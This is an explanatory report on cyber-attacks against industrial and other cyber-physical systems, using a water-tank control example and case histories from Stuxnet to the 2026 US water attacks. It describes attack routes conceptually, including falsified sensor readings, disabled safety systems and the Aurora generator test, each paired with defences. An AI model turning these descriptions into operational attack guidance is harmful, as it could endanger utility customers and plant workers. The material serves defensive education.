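# Cyber-attacks on physical systems, and the risks that machine-learning defences add

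## What is a cyber-physical system?

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process. Examples include waterworks, power grids, refineries, modern cars and pacemakers. The computers measure something, such as a water level or the speed of a motor, calculate a response and drive a machine accordingly. Automatic control is much older than computers (the steam governor dates from 1788), but over the past few decades engineers have replaced relays and analogue circuits with small computers, and have increasingly connected those computers over the same kind of network that offices use. Cardenas (2019), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security Knowledge Area*, credits Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation with coining the term in 2006 for a programme seeking principles common to water, transport, energy and other industries.

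People who run plants more often use the term operational technology (OT), meaning the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. The 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers heating systems, electronic door locks and railway control, as well as factories and power stations. An intruder in an OT network may be able to move machinery, in addition to stealing or destroying data, which is also possible in an office network.

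### The control loop

Nearly all of these systems use a control loop. A sensor measures some property of the process and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the value it is meant to maintain, and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor. The actuator changes the process, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats, with a period that ranges from a few milliseconds to a few minutes. In industry the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that runs a fairly simple program over and over. Its only information about the process comes from its sensors.

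Take a water tank with a base of 2 square metres. A pump fills it at 0.02 cubic metres a second whenever the pump runs, and water leaves at a constant 0.01 cubic metres a second. The controller starts the pump when the level falls to 0.5 m and stops it when the level reaches 0.8 m. (Many controllers have a single set point and adjust their output continuously. Here the two switching levels do the same job.) The level changes at a speed equal to the net flow divided by the area of the base:

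- Pump on: (0.02 − 0.01) / 2 = 0.005 m per second, so the level rises 0.05 m every ten seconds.
- Pump off: (0 − 0.01) / 2 = −0.005 m per second, so the level falls 0.05 m every ten seconds.

Filling or draining the 0.3 m between the switching levels therefore takes a minute, so a tank that is working normally fills and drains once every two minutes, all day.

Operators monitor and adjust the loop through a screen called the human-machine interface. It shows the water level and the state of the pump, and lets an operator change the switching levels or stop the pump manually. The screen gets its figures from the controller, so an operator away from the tank sees only the reported level. This matches the real level only if everything between the tank and the screen works correctly and has not been tampered with. A database called the historian stores past measurements and commands. If it records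 one row every ten seconds, it collects 8,640 rows a day.

In larger plants, the output of one control loop serves as the set point of another. A supervisory computer might raise the tank's switching levels in the evening, when the town uses more water, while the controller still runs the pump.

The tank also needs a safety system to keep the water below its rim, at 1.1 m, if the controller fails. A safety system is separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit. Here, it is a float switch that cuts the pump at 1.0 m, whatever the controller commands. If the controller failed to stop the pump at 0.8 m, the water would reach the float switch forty seconds later. Without the switch, it would spill over the rim twenty seconds after that.

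A refinery or chemical plant has a more elaborate version, the safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, logic and valves. Cardenas describes it as one of several layers of protection, coming after ordinary control and operator alarms and before relief valves, dikes and finally evacuation plans. Designers traditionally kept the safety system physically apart from the control system so that a fault in one could not spread to the other. Some newer products combine the two or let them exchange data, which gives operators more information but reduces that separation. Cardenas also points out that engineers designed these protections against accidents and generally assumed that failures would be independent of each other. An attacker who knows about the float switch can try to disable it first.

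### The layers of a plant network

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which sorts them into levels by how close they are to the physical process. The levels in the table follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. The last column shows where the tank fits.

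| Level | What it contains | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that switches the pump |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | The operator's screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The historian |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Email, billing |

The float switch does not appear. It is a mechanical device wired straight to the pump's power supply, and no network reaches it.

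The levels are used to control which machines can communicate with each other. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a billing computer on level 4 cannot send anything directly to a controller on level 1. Many plants add a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone, between the business and plant networks. A stricter option is a data diode, hardware that physically lets data travel in only one direction, so the office can receive the historian's records but cannot send anything back.

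In practice the separation is incomplete, because managers want production figures, suppliers want to diagnose their machines remotely, and some plants now send data to cloud services. Other plants never had much separation. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that recent attacks on hundreds of US water systems involved devices exposed to the internet, some with default passwords or no password.

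Machine learning is already used at most of these levels. According to CISA, predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3, for instance to spot early signs of a failing machine, while large language models typically run at the business levels and may process data exported from the plant.

### How OT differs from office IT

Protecting a plant the way a company protects its laptops is difficult for several reasons, the first of which is the age of the equipment. NIST puts the lifetime of a typical IT component at three to five years and that of an OT component at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. Cardenas gives at least 25 years for the assets of most industrial control systems, probably because a whole installation outlives many of its parts. A plant therefore runs on equipment from a time when designers could assume that everyone on the network belonged there. Such devices often lack the memory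 or processing power for modern security features, and the manufacturer may have stopped issuing fixes. Slow change also helps attackers. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, notes that a plant's wiring diagrams and device addresses may stay valid for 20 years or more, so a stolen copy remains useful to an attacker.

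Patching, the installation of software fixes, is also harder in a plant than on an office laptop, which patches itself and restarts overnight. The plant's owner and supplier both need to test the fix first, and the restart may mean stopping production, which operators have to schedule days or weeks ahead. For some safety-critical equipment, a patch can invalidate the safety certificate.

NIST's guide records some of the reasons for this caution. At NASA, a security patch and the restart that followed stopped a large engineering oven. A fire broke out and destroyed spacecraft hardware, and nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours because the restart had also interfered with the alarm. In 2008, an update to a single Windows computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia reset data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a fall in the cooling water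 and shut the plant down for 48 hours. In another case, a routine scan for devices on a network caused a nine-foot robot arm to swing through half a circle. No attacker was involved in any of these events. These anecdotes don't show how often a patch goes wrong, but they explain why plant engineers treat security software as one more thing that can break the plant. That attitude extends naturally to learned defences, meaning those whose behaviour comes from training on data.

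A third difference is the protocols, the rules by which devices exchange messages. Modbus, a common one, dates from 1979. It originally ran over serial cables inside the plant, and engineers later adapted it to internet-style networks. Like many industrial protocols of its age, it has no built-in way to check who sent a message. As a result, any computer that can reach the tank's controller over the network can make it start the pump.

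Secure versions of the common protocols have existed since the early 2000s. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises a study in which CISA interviewed operators in water, energy, chemicals, transport and food about why they do not use them. The main reason was cost, since upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally. Operators also worried about delay, because one standard for electrical substations requires certain protective messages to arrive within three milliseconds, and checking a signature takes time on a slow processor. Some feared that a digital certificate would expire unnoticed and that devices would then discard a critical safety message. Many also resisted partly because they mistakenly assumed that secure communication means encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace.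 Signing alone leaves a message readable while proving who sent it and that nobody has altered it, which is most of what matters for a pump command.

These practical obstacles reflect a different order of priorities. Office security puts great weight on confidentiality, but OT puts safety first. Integrity (nobody has tampered with the commands and readings) and availability (the system keeps running) come next, and confidentiality is usually last. NIST states that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." An office system can reasonably lock an account after several wrong passwords, but a control room cannot lock out an operator who mistypes during an emergency. Similarly, a paramedic may need access to a patient's implant without knowing any password.

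According to the Australian guidance, safety may require, depending on the plant, that any added security system behave predictably, that engineers understand its weaknesses in depth, and that it fail in expected ways. A simple rule such as "cut the pump at 1.0 m" easily meets that standard, but it is much less clear that a machine-learning model can.

OT does have one feature that favours the defender, which is its regularity. Its network traffic is far more repetitive than an office's, and the process has to obey physical laws, so the tank's level cannot jump by 0.3 m in ten seconds. A model can learn these patterns.

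### Training a model and counting its errors

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the model is to have a program set those numbers from recorded examples, instead of having an engineer work them out by hand. For the tank, the formula might predict that the level ten seconds from now will be the present level plus *a* if the pump is on, or plus *b* if it is off. The program starts with arbitrary values for *a* and *b*, predicts levels for rows in the historian, compares them with the levels the sensor reported, and shifts both numbers a little in the direction that reduces the error. After enough rounds, *a* settles near 0.05 and *b* near −0.05, though the program contains no information about pumps or the area of the base. Engineers then test the model on rows they kept out of training, to see whether it has captured a real pattern or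 only fits the rows it was trained on. A model for a real plant may have hundreds of inputs and millions of parameters, but it is trained in much the same way and has the same weakness, which is that it reflects the plant as it was when the data were recorded. If the tank were fitted with a pump that delivers 0.03 cubic metres a second, the level would rise 0.10 m every ten seconds, and the model would predict half that rise until someone retrained it.

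Some models learn from examples labelled "normal" or "attack". Others learn only from data on normal operation and recognise departures from it. The second approach suits plants better because few have any recorded attacks.

A detector built on such a model can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is an alarm when there is no attack. A missed attack is an attack that raises no alarm. Researchers usually summarise the two with these measures:

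- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms).
- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches: true alarms / (true alarms + missed attacks).
- F1 combines them into one number between 0 and 1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a detector checks the tank for attacks in each of the 8,640 ten-second intervals in a day, and an attack is under way in 40 of them. The detector raises an alarm in 50 intervals, 30 of which belong to the attack, so it produces 20 false alarms and misses 10 attack intervals. Precision is 30/50, or 0.60, recall is 30/40, or 0.75, and F1 is about 0.67.

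Accuracy, the share of all intervals that the detector judges correctly, would be 99.7% here. But because attacks are so rare, a detector that never raised an alarm would have 99.5% accuracy and zero recall. This is the main reason for preferring precision and recall to accuracy.

F1 gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight, which few plants would do. At the tank, a false alarm sends an operator on a short walk, and a missed attack might spill water on the floor. In a refinery, a false alarm that stops production is expensive, and a missed attack could kill someone. Two detectors with the same F1 can therefore differ greatly in value to the people who use them.

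## How does a cyber-attack damage machines or injure people?

An intruder in a plant's network can only change data. To cause damage, the attacker has to make the control loop apply energy from the plant's own pumps, boilers and generators in the wrong amount or at the wrong moment. Cardenas marks eight points in and around the loop where an attacker can interfere, from the sensor to the supervisor's computer, including one where the attacker physically attacks the equipment. Cary and Cebul (2020) write in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* that a destructive attack also has to keep defenders from stopping it in time.

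### The routes from data to damage

A controller acts on the readings it receives, so an attacker who can falsify them does not need to tamper with the controller. In Cary and Cebul's example, a pipeline's controller receives false pressure readings and raises the pressure until the pipe bursts or a safety mechanism operates. A relief valve, held shut by a spring until excess pressure forces it open, normally prevents the burst. Similarly, a falsely low temperature reading can make a controller overheat a furnace, unless a separate temperature switch cuts off the fuel.

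Attackers can also cause false readings from outside the network. Cardenas mentions loudspeakers that disrupt a drone's gyroscope. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) describes a 2016 experiment in which infrared light aimed at a medical pump's sensor made the pump deliver up to 3.33 times the intended amount of fluid. Better shielding and a second sensor to check the first help against such attacks.

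An attacker can also skip the sensors and command the actuators, either by sending them messages or by rewriting the controller's program. The typical danger for spinning machines is overspeed. The Stuxnet malware broke Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed. Turbines usually carry an overspeed trip, a separate device that cuts off the steam above a fixed speed, and grid protection disconnects a generator whose frequency strays too far. Blocking a command can do as much harm as forging one. If the command to open a cooling valve never arrives, a chemical reactor keeps heating, and a reaction that speeds up with temperature can run away. Engineers guard against loss of cooling with valves that spring open when they lose their signal, and with a high-temperature trip that stops the feed.

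Changing a set point or an alarm limit is harder to notice, because every device still works as designed. Suppose an attacker raises the level at which the tank's pump stops from 0.8 m to 0.95 m. The water stays below the float switch and nothing spills. But if the controller later fails to stop the pump, the water will reach the rim 30 seconds after passing the stop level, instead of 60. Changing an alarm limit also does no damage by itself, but it removes a warning. Many controllers can reject set points outside a fixed range, which would stop someone from entering 5 m but probably not 0.95 m.

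Power grids are vulnerable to a larger version of this. Operators run a grid so that it can lose any one generator, substation or line and keep working. Cardenas points out that this approach assumes protective equipment will react as configured. If an attacker has altered the configuration, one ordinary fault could spread into a much bigger failure.

Taking away the operators' view or control does no harm while the automatic control works properly, but it stops people from stepping in when it doesn't. Cary and Cebul distinguish between blinding operators and misleading them. An attacker who shuts down the screens has to do the damage quickly, because operators will notice that the screens are dead. Showing false but normal-looking data gives the attacker more time, but the compromised screen must still let operators issue commands, or they may discover the attack when it doesn't respond.

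The usual remedy is manual control, in which someone goes to the machine, reads a gauge and turns a valve. How well this works depends on the speed of the process. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of fluoride dosing at a Malaysian waterworks, where a change in the dose takes 27 minutes to begin to show at the outlet. That delay leaves some time to act, but someone watching the outlet would not know of a wrong dose until it had passed. The tank can overflow in under two minutes, and a generator can be damaged in a fraction of a second.

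Disabling a safety system has no immediate physical effect. The plant runs as before, possibly for years, until something pushes it past a limit. The Triton malware, discovered in 2017, targeted a safety system. The main protection is to keep these systems off the control network, as with the tank's float switch.

### The frozen sensor

The tank shows how a false reading and a safety system interact. The pump is running and the water stands at 0.6 m when an attacker freezes the level reading at that value. The controller stops the pump only when the reading reaches 0.8 m, which it now never does, so the water keeps rising at 0.005 m per second:

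- Float switch, at 1.0 m: (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.005 = 80 seconds.
- Rim, at 1.1 m: (1.1 − 0.6) / 0.005 = 100 seconds.

If the float switch works, it stops the pump after 80 seconds, and the attack only leaves the tank fuller than usual. If the switch has stuck or someone has bypassed it, the pump keeps running and the tank overflows 20 seconds later. The operator's screen shows a steady 0.6 m throughout.

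If the attacker instead freezes the same reading while the pump is off, the tank drains. The controller starts the pump only when the reading falls to 0.5 m, so the pump stays off and the tank is empty after 0.6 / 0.005 = 120 seconds. The float switch does not help, because a safety system covers only the hazards its designers anticipated, and this one was designed to prevent overflow. The town loses its supply, and any pump further down the line may run dry and overheat.

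Severe harm therefore usually requires both a manipulated process and a safety layer that has failed or was never installed. This makes severe accidents rare. Suppose the controller fails to stop the pump once in ten years, and the float switch sticks one time in a hundred. If the two failures are unrelated, the tank will overflow about once in a thousand years.

An attacker who causes the first failure on purpose chooses when the controller fails, so the ten-year figure no longer applies, and each attempt has a one-in-a-hundred chance of flooding the floor. If the switch were a programmable device on the same network, the attacker could disable it first, and an overflow would be close to certain.

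### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007, Idaho National Laboratory ran a test for the US Department of Homeland Security to see whether commands alone could wreck a large machine. The test, on a 27-ton diesel generator, took three minutes. *Aurora*, Waltman's article on the files that the department released in 2014, reports that the test took almost a year to plan and cost over two million dollars.

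A generator connected to the grid turns in step with it, so their voltages rise and fall together. When a circuit breaker disconnects the generator, the generator speeds up or slows down and drifts out of step. Closing the breaker while the generator is out of step joins two voltages that no longer match. A very large current flows and forces the rotor back into step almost at once, which twists the shaft violently. Protective relays, the devices that control the breakers, can prevent this with a synchronism check, which blocks the breaker from closing unless the voltages on its two sides match.

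*Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) describes the video of the test. The testers put the generator through more than a dozen hits. The machine jolted, small pieces flew off the coupling between the engine and the generator, and eventually white smoke filled the room. The torque reportedly reached five times its normal value. The generator was damaged and the engine was beyond repair. The test had no noticeable effect on the surrounding grid.

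The test followed the same pattern as the tank. The relay had a synchronism check, which the testers disabled as part of the simulated attack. Zeller notes that other obvious protections were missing, including vibration switches and a speed limit on the engine. He also thinks the demonstration understated what an outsider would have to do first. An attacker would need to know how the generator connected to the grid, break into a communications channel that happened to be unencrypted, and get past at least one password. The relay would then have alerted the operators that someone had gained access to its settings. He mainly recommends putting synchronism checks on every breaker that can separate the generator from the grid, and imposing a delay before a breaker can close again. Zeller worked for a company that makes such relays, so he had some interest in saying they could solve the problem,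 but both measures are cheap and follow directly from the physics.

Perry Pederson, who directed the government programme behind the test, calls the hack itself "fairly trivial" for someone with an engineering background and access to substation equipment (Langner, *Aurora revisited by its original project lead*, 2014). He says finding the weakness took a team of talented engineers a lot of work. Attackers do not have to repeat that work, because the idea has been public since 2007.

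People in the industry still disagree about how much the test proved. Energy Central's *Do we still need to worry about a big cyberattack on the power grid?*, an opinion piece, reviews barriers like those on Zeller's list and concludes that a purely cyber version of the attack would probably have failed outside a laboratory, especially today. Control Global's *18 years later* disagrees, treating Aurora as a gap in the grid's physical protection and arguing that network monitoring would not identify an attack because no malware is involved.

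The Energy Central piece is mostly about how hard it is to reach the breaker, and the Control Global piece is mostly about what happens once somebody has. The 2007 test gives good evidence only on the second point. An ordinary switching mistake can do the same damage, as the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) points out, which is a practical reason to close the gap in any case.

### A car and an insulin pump

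With a car or a medical device, the person at risk is often also the last layer of protection. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over a mobile phone network. They got in through the car's entertainment and communication system and reached the driving controls from there. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* explains that their earlier work on other cars had required them to plug a computer into the vehicle.

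CERT/CC's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a public notice of the flaw, lists what researchers could do to a Jeep. They disabled the transmission, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to restore it. At lower speeds they could kill the engine, slam on the brakes or disable them. They could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse. According to the notice, the manufacturer's safety systems reduce the effects of such an attack but do not completely prevent it. At the time, the manufacturer knew of no unlawful remote hack of any of its vehicles.

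Fiat-Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. According to IBTimes UK's *Fiat-Chrysler releases fix for 1.4m vehicles after hackers take control*, the company also said that the attack had required extensive technical knowledge and prolonged physical access to a vehicle. But what researchers learn from studying one car, perhaps for months, can apply to every car with the same software. In 2025 the security firm PCAutomotive showed an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf that began over Bluetooth and continued over the internet. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that the firm could turn the steering wheel while the car was moving.

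The best-known attack demonstrated on a medical device targeted an insulin pump, which a person with diabetes wears on the body. Too much insulin can kill by lowering blood sugar, and too little is also dangerous because blood sugar rises. Li, Raghunathan and Jha (2011), in *Hijacking an insulin pump*, attacked a popular commercial system in their laboratory. Niu and Lam explain that the system's radio messages had no standard cryptographic protection, so the researchers could work out the whole protocol with radio equipment anyone could buy. An attacker who picked up the device's identification number could then take full control of the pump. The attacker had to be near the pump. Niu and Lam put the range of the early experiments at 20 metres or more, and at a 2012 conference an engineer showed that a fatal dose was possible from 300 feet.

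In *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that a person nearby could make several pump models deliver too much insulin or none. The manufacturer recalled the pumps because it could not update them. The FDA knew of no patients who had been harmed.

Newer pumps encrypt their messages and have preset limits on the dose and its rate. Some also suspend insulin when the measured glucose falls too low. These safeguards serve the same purpose as the float switch, but the low-glucose cut-off depends on the glucose reading, so an attacker who falsifies the reading defeats both the control and the cut-off. Manufacturers' manuals leave most of the monitoring to patients, which Niu and Lam consider unrealistic because patients can't monitor the pump while they sleep.

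### How much does an attacker need to know?

Many specialists think serious physical damage is hard to cause, because breaking into a network and understanding a plant are different skills. Cary and Cebul argue this in detail. To burst a pipeline, an attacker has to know how much pressure the pipe can take, which pumps feed that section and which safety features could prevent the burst. Unlike with cars, little of this knowledge carries over to the next target, because even two factories that make the same product may have very different control systems. Past attackers have spent up to seven months inside a network before acting.

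Even skilled groups make mistakes. In 2014, a copy of Havex, malware that gathers information about industrial networks, was reportedly discovered because it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. The attackers behind Triton also shut their target down by accident, through an error in their code. A safety system that shuts the plant down when it cannot confirm that conditions are safe makes experimenting on a live plant very risky for an intruder.

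Some of this knowledge may be getting easier to obtain. Cary and Cebul expected the best groups to train machine-learning models on stolen historian records and rehearse attacks on those models. Mattos and colleagues similarly assume an attacker who estimates the plant's behaviour by watching how it responds to commands, though they admit that incident reports rarely mention this. Their evidence is indirect, such as long delays between a break-in and any disruption, and intruders who altered operating settings. They suspect that investigators are missing such preparation, but the same evidence fits attackers who were busy with something else.

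An attacker may not need to understand a process to push it to its limits. Someone who finds a pump's controls open on the internet can switch the pump on and leave it on. Mattos and colleagues mention a 2025 incident in which intruders in the control system of a Norwegian dam tried to enter a value of 999%, which nobody who understood the dam would have done. Zeller warns that someone flipping a breaker's manual switch at random could still damage a generator. On an insulin system, an attacker can record a genuine dose command and send it again without being able to read it. Niu and Lam rate the ability needed for this as low, but rate it as high for an attack that harms one particular patient while staying within the normal dose limits.

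The record on water systems so far mostly supports the first view. Mattos and colleagues collected 30 publicly known cyber-attacks on water and wastewater facilities over 11 years and found that none had contaminated the water supply. They credit this largely to operators who noticed something wrong and switched to manual control. The sample is small and leaves out any attack that nobody noticed or reported. The lack of contamination is also as much evidence about the operators as about the attackers. A crude attack is easy to notice, but that helps only if an operator is there to see it and the process is slow enough to give them time to act.

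An attacker's knowledge seems to matter most for getting past the protections. The malware that cut power in Kyiv in 2016 used guessed names for devices its developers had not identified, which was enough to cause a short blackout, but its attempt to disrupt the grid's protective equipment failed. An attacker who knew only how to start the tank's pump would also fail because of a float switch they had never heard of, but would flood the floor at a waterworks that had never installed one.

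## What harm have these attacks done so far?

Attackers have wrecked centrifuges and damaged a blast furnace. They have also cut power to parts of Ukraine and interrupted the water supply in American towns, usually for a few hours. The quality of the evidence varies a lot, because companies seldom publish what went wrong inside their plants and attackers tend to exaggerate the damage.

One of the oldest cases is also one of the best documented, and few later ones have a convicted attacker, a clear motive and measured damage. Vitek Boden, an engineer who had helped install the radio-controlled sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia, was turned down for a job with the local council. In early 2000 he drove around the district with a computer and a radio transmitter, sending false commands to the pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, creeks and the grounds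 of a hotel. Police stopped his car and found the equipment, and a court sent him to prison for two years.

### From Stuxnet to Triton

The Stuxnet malware, which a Belarusian security firm discovered in June 2010, attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant's centrifuges normally spun at about 1,064 turns a second. Stuxnet sped them up to 1,410, close to the most the rotors could withstand, for 15 minutes, and some weeks later slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. An older version closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while showing the control room a 21-second loop of normal readings.

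Stuxnet's code leaves little doubt about its purpose, but the damage it did has to be inferred. International inspectors' figures show that Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, concluded that Stuxnet had probably broken them. The timing fits, but this type of centrifuge often failed anyway, and Iran admitted only to problems with a limited number. Iran replaced the machines within months and continued enriching uranium. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility.

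The German steel mill case rests almost entirely on one short passage in the 2014 annual report of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Intruders used targeted emails to get into a steelworks' office network and moved from there into the production network. Control components began to fail, until workers could no longer shut down a blast furnace in the normal way, and the plant suffered massive damage. The agency did not name the mill, date the attack or identify the attackers. It had no obvious reason to invent the incident, but outsiders can't check its account. It is also unclear whether the attackers meant to break the furnace or did so by accident, in a network they did not understand.

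The evidence for the Ukrainian blackouts is much better. On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 230,000 customers of three regional electricity companies for between one and six hours. They had spent months in the companies' networks and stolen the passwords that staff used to log in remotely. Operators watched the cursors on their screens move as the attackers opened the breakers. The attackers also corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers again from the control room. Crews drove out and closed them by hand, and the companies ran with reduced automation for months afterwards.

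A year later, on the night of 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. The city lost about a fifth of its electricity for a little over an hour. This time the software issued the commands itself. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, later argued from the code that the attackers had also meant to damage equipment. If their attempt to disable the protective relays had worked, operators restoring the power might have caused that damage without knowing that the protection had gone. In 2020 the United States charged six officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, in connection with both blackouts. Russia denies involvement.

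Triton, the malware aimed at a safety system, was discovered because it kept shutting down the plant. In June 2017 a safety controller shut down part of a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia, which reporters later identified as Petro Rabigh. The staff and the supplier thought the equipment was faulty and restarted it. A larger shutdown followed in August, and this time investigators found the malware. The safety controller runs the same calculation on several processors and compares the results. The attackers' code had made the results differ, so the controller brought the process to a safe state, as designed. Nobody was hurt, and the known harm was lost production.

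The US government sanctioned a Moscow research institute over Triton in 2020 and unsealed charges against one of its employees in 2022. The attackers' aim is less certain than their identity. Disabling a safety system makes most sense as preparation for an explosion or a gas leak, but investigators discovered the attack before it went any further.

### Cruder attacks, 2021 to 2025

Later incidents were more numerous and mostly less sophisticated, and one of the most famous may not have been an attack. In February 2021 an operator at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, a caustic chemical that waterworks use in small doses, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He put it back at once. Officials announced that a hacker had tried to poison the town. Many lists of cyber-attacks still include the incident, although two years later the former city manager said an employee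 had probably caused it by mistake, and the FBI said it had not been able to confirm an intrusion.

In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published security-camera footage from an Iranian steelworks that shows a machine spilling molten steel and a fire starting. The company acknowledged that it had been attacked but said the attack had done no structural damage. This is one of very few cases in which outsiders can see the physical effect of an attack, though the video doesn't show how the group caused it.

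In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the US government links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, got into a controller at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. Workers ran the station by hand, and customers kept their water. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, reports that the group compromised at least 75 devices in that campaign. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, mentions an earlier attempt, in April 2020, to raise chlorine levels in Israeli drinking water.

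In January 2024 attackers disrupted a municipal heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, leaving people in more than 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days in freezing weather. The malware, FrostyGoop, could command the heating controllers because Modbus does not check who sent a command. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, it was the ninth known piece of malware built for OT, and it works from outside the plant's network if the controller is reachable over the internet. Ukraine's security service disclosed the attack, so the effect is well established. It is less clear who did it, although Russia is the obvious suspect.

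On 7 April 2025 intruders opened a valve at the dam on Lake Risevatnet in western Norway. They got in through an internet-facing control panel with a weak password. The valve released 497 litres a second more than the required minimum flow for about four hours before anyone noticed, or some 7 million extra litres in all. Nothing flooded, because the river below can carry around 20,000 litres a second. That August the head of Norway's police security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. A video of the control panel had appeared on the messaging service Telegram, which suggests that the hackers were more interested in publicity than in releasing the water.

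The Polish attack of 29 December 2025 was larger and came closer to serious harm, though nobody lost electricity or heat. According to CERT Polska, the national incident response team, the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. At the farms, they corrupted the devices that link each site to the grid operator. The operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program designed to erase the computers.

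Investigators agree that the attackers worked for Russia but disagree about which service. CERT Polska's evidence pointed to a group that Western governments link to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Dragos blames Electrum, its name for the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts. According to daily.dev's summary of its annual report, Dragos calls this attack the first major coordinated one on small, scattered energy sources.

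### The American water attacks of July 2026

War between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. By March, according to the FBI advisory, a group affiliated with Iran had begun interfering with internet-exposed controllers at American water, energy and local government sites. The intruders copied the controllers' programs and altered or deleted parts of them. At one site they left the ordinary control program working but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. Such changes also disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so a process could become unsafe without warning.

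This is more dangerous than putting a slogan on a screen. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) describes the same change in that group's methods during a campaign against water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. If the example tank's only high-level alarm were inside its controller, an attacker could delete the alarm along with the rule that stops the pump, and only the float switch would then prevent an overflow. In the cases the agencies describe, the reported consequences were limited to disruption and financial loss.

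The attacks on Minnesota began on 26 July, four days after the agencies updated their advisory. On Monday 27 July, a water operator in Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the treatment plant's pump had stopped. Stengle and Tucker (2026), in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*, report that the attackers had shut down the controls for both the well and the plant, leaving the city with only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use less water. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours, according to McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*.

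Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, lost communication with its water equipment until Tuesday afternoon, but crews kept the system running with no change in water levels or quality. Maple Plain declared a brief state of emergency. In Clayton County, near Atlanta, a pumping station failed in the middle of the night and officials told people to boil their water.

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 30 July, helps to explain these differences. Some of the controllers only monitored equipment, while others controlled it, and some utilities could switch to manual operation more easily than others. The alert lists flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. Loss of pressure is a health risk even if nobody tampers with the treatment chemicals,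 because the pressure in a water main normally keeps dirty groundwater out. When it drops, groundwater can seep in through cracks and joints, so a stopped pump can lead to a boil-water notice.

Some attackers also changed the controllers' passwords, locking out the operators. An analyst at WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this had forced utilities into "sustained manual operations" (*Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water*, 2026). So even if a utility restored supply within hours, it could be without automatic control for much longer.

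The number of affected systems depends on the date and on who was counting:

- On 28 July Minnesota's IT agency announced attacks on more than 30 systems in the state, as Vicens (2026), in *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*, reported.
- On 1 August Michigan added nine, all of them operating safely, according to Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).
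- On 6 August unnamed sources cited in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* put the number of states at a dozen or more. The FBI had confirmed at least seven.
- On 18 August Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, published counts for CSIS that drew on press reports. The table in Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) has 36 attacks in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in Alabama, which makes 51.
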